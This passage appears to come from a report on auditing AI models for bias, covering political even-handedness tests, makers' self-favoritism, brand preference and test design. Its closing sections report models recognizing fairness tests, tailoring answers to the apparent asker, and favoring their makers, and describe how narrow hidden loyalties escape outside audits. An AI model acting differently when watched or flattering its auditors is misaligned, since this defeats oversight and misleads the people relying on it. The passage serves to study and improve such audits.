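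These results don't necessarily contradict the résumé study. With 24,024 pairs per model, Gao and colleagues could detect a gap of one percentage point, but one of Young and Matthews's two experiments couldn't rule out a gap of about 20 points in decisions to prescribe strong opioids. Young and Matthews correctly say they detected no difference, rather than claiming to have proved equal treatment. Auditors who find no gap should report the smallest one they could have detected.

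### Developers' tests of political bias

Developers have tested their own models for political bias by using pairs of requests from opposite sides. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The requests in each pair were for the same kind of work, such as essays defending Democratic and Republican health policy. The company then used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the two responses were equally helpful and thorough.

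| Model | Score for even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's own model graded the test, which is the obvious objection to it, but GPT-5 agreed with that model's judgments on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that the two models' grades differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them politely failed to do what the user had asked. Anthropic also tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their usual instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, which may have affected the ranking.

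For a pattern case, the more serious problem is that the score doesn't show which party the model favored. If a score of 94 percent means that about 81 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, a model that favored Democrats in 41 of them and Republicans in 40 would get the same score as one that favored the same party in all 81. The first model has no tilt, while the second is nine standard deviations from an even split. The two requests in a pair are also different tasks, so an honest writer might find better evidence for one side.

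OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The answers showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

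That last figure is reassuring about ordinary use but is weak evidence about political conversations, because most conversations with ChatGPT are about other subjects. If 1 response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses could be as much as 10 percent of the political ones.

### Do models favor their makers?

Companies have an interest in how their models describe them, and outsiders have started to test whether models favor their makers. Finke and Casper publicly registered their plan before asking 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories that were bad for one of those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favorably than other companies'. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is impartial. For each of the four, chance alone would produce a result this strong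 less than once in 100,000 tests.

There was no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. But the search found only two news stories about Alibaba, and the researchers added ten by hand, so there were few chances to detect a bias in its models. Some accusations are also weak, so a more favorable answer isn't always less accurate. Finke and Casper leave open whether the developers wanted this behavior, caused it by accident, or had no part in it.

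*Value Leakage* (2026) used a different test and found a different result for OpenAI. Models read a social-media post about artificial general intelligence and estimated the chance that language models would lead to it by 2035. Different versions of the post tagged different companies. Some models gave higher estimates when the post tagged their own maker, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 didn't, and Gemini's estimates were lower. GPT-5.5 was also among the models in Finke and Casper's experiment, so a model may protect its maker's reputation without being more optimistic about its maker's technology. Testers therefore have good reason to choose the kind of decision before they start.

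Favoritism in open-ended advice is harder to measure because there may be no label to swap. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten commercial and cultural topics. The two American models markedly favored American brands and culture, while DeepSeek was more balanced. But the number of American brands that an unbiased list of laptops should contain depends on which laptops are good and where the user can buy them, so choosing a baseline is a problem here, as it was in *Hazelwood*.

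### How testing a model differs from testing a person

A model is in some ways a much better test subject than the delivery manager. It can judge the same application a thousand times at little cost, without remembering it or getting tired. One set of weights also makes all the decisions, which avoids the problem in *Wal-Mart*.

Party labels cause more trouble because changing the party can change the meaning of the text being judged. It barely affects a driver's application, but a plan to reform the police means something different if it comes from the other party. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore used party labels only on claims with no political content. Even on those claims, training made two models more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats and made a third less suspicious of them.

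The way a label appears can change the result of a test. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of indicating a user's race, including names, dialect and explicit statements. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on the same questions, some of these made it look biased in favor of Black users and others against them. A prompt could similarly indicate a person's party through a registration, a campaign job or a slogan. The investigators should test several of these and decide beforehand how to combine the results.

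Developers also replace models far more often than people change their habits. OpenAI's models went from favoring white names by 2.1 points in 2023 to favoring Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and by 2026 Gao and colleagues found no significant gap. A model's settings can also change its decisions. In Young and Matthews' experiments, the same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and how they ran it. So a test of the current model is poor evidence about rejections made a year ago.

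Models may also recognize that someone is testing them. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, then asked them to say in their own words what the request had been for. The models described it as a test for fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They ranked all four applicants equally every time, and did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The ties therefore don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference, but a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal one. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, the models described it as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time.

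A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models questions from opinion surveys. When the models had no information about the asker, 70 to 77 percent of their answers to the most partisan questions were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time.

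Some of the models may have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, but the last result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Answers to a political questionnaire therefore depend partly on a model's guess about who is asking. To reduce both problems, the county's investigators should submit their test applications through the department's ordinary form, mixed with real ones.

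Even a well-disguised test covers only a small share of the situations a model will meet, because, as Cen and colleagues point out, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length and detail. Auditors who can only query a model from outside have struggled to detect loyalties that appear under narrow conditions. A negative result is therefore good evidence about the kinds of applications in the test, but much weaker evidence that the model has no secret loyalty.
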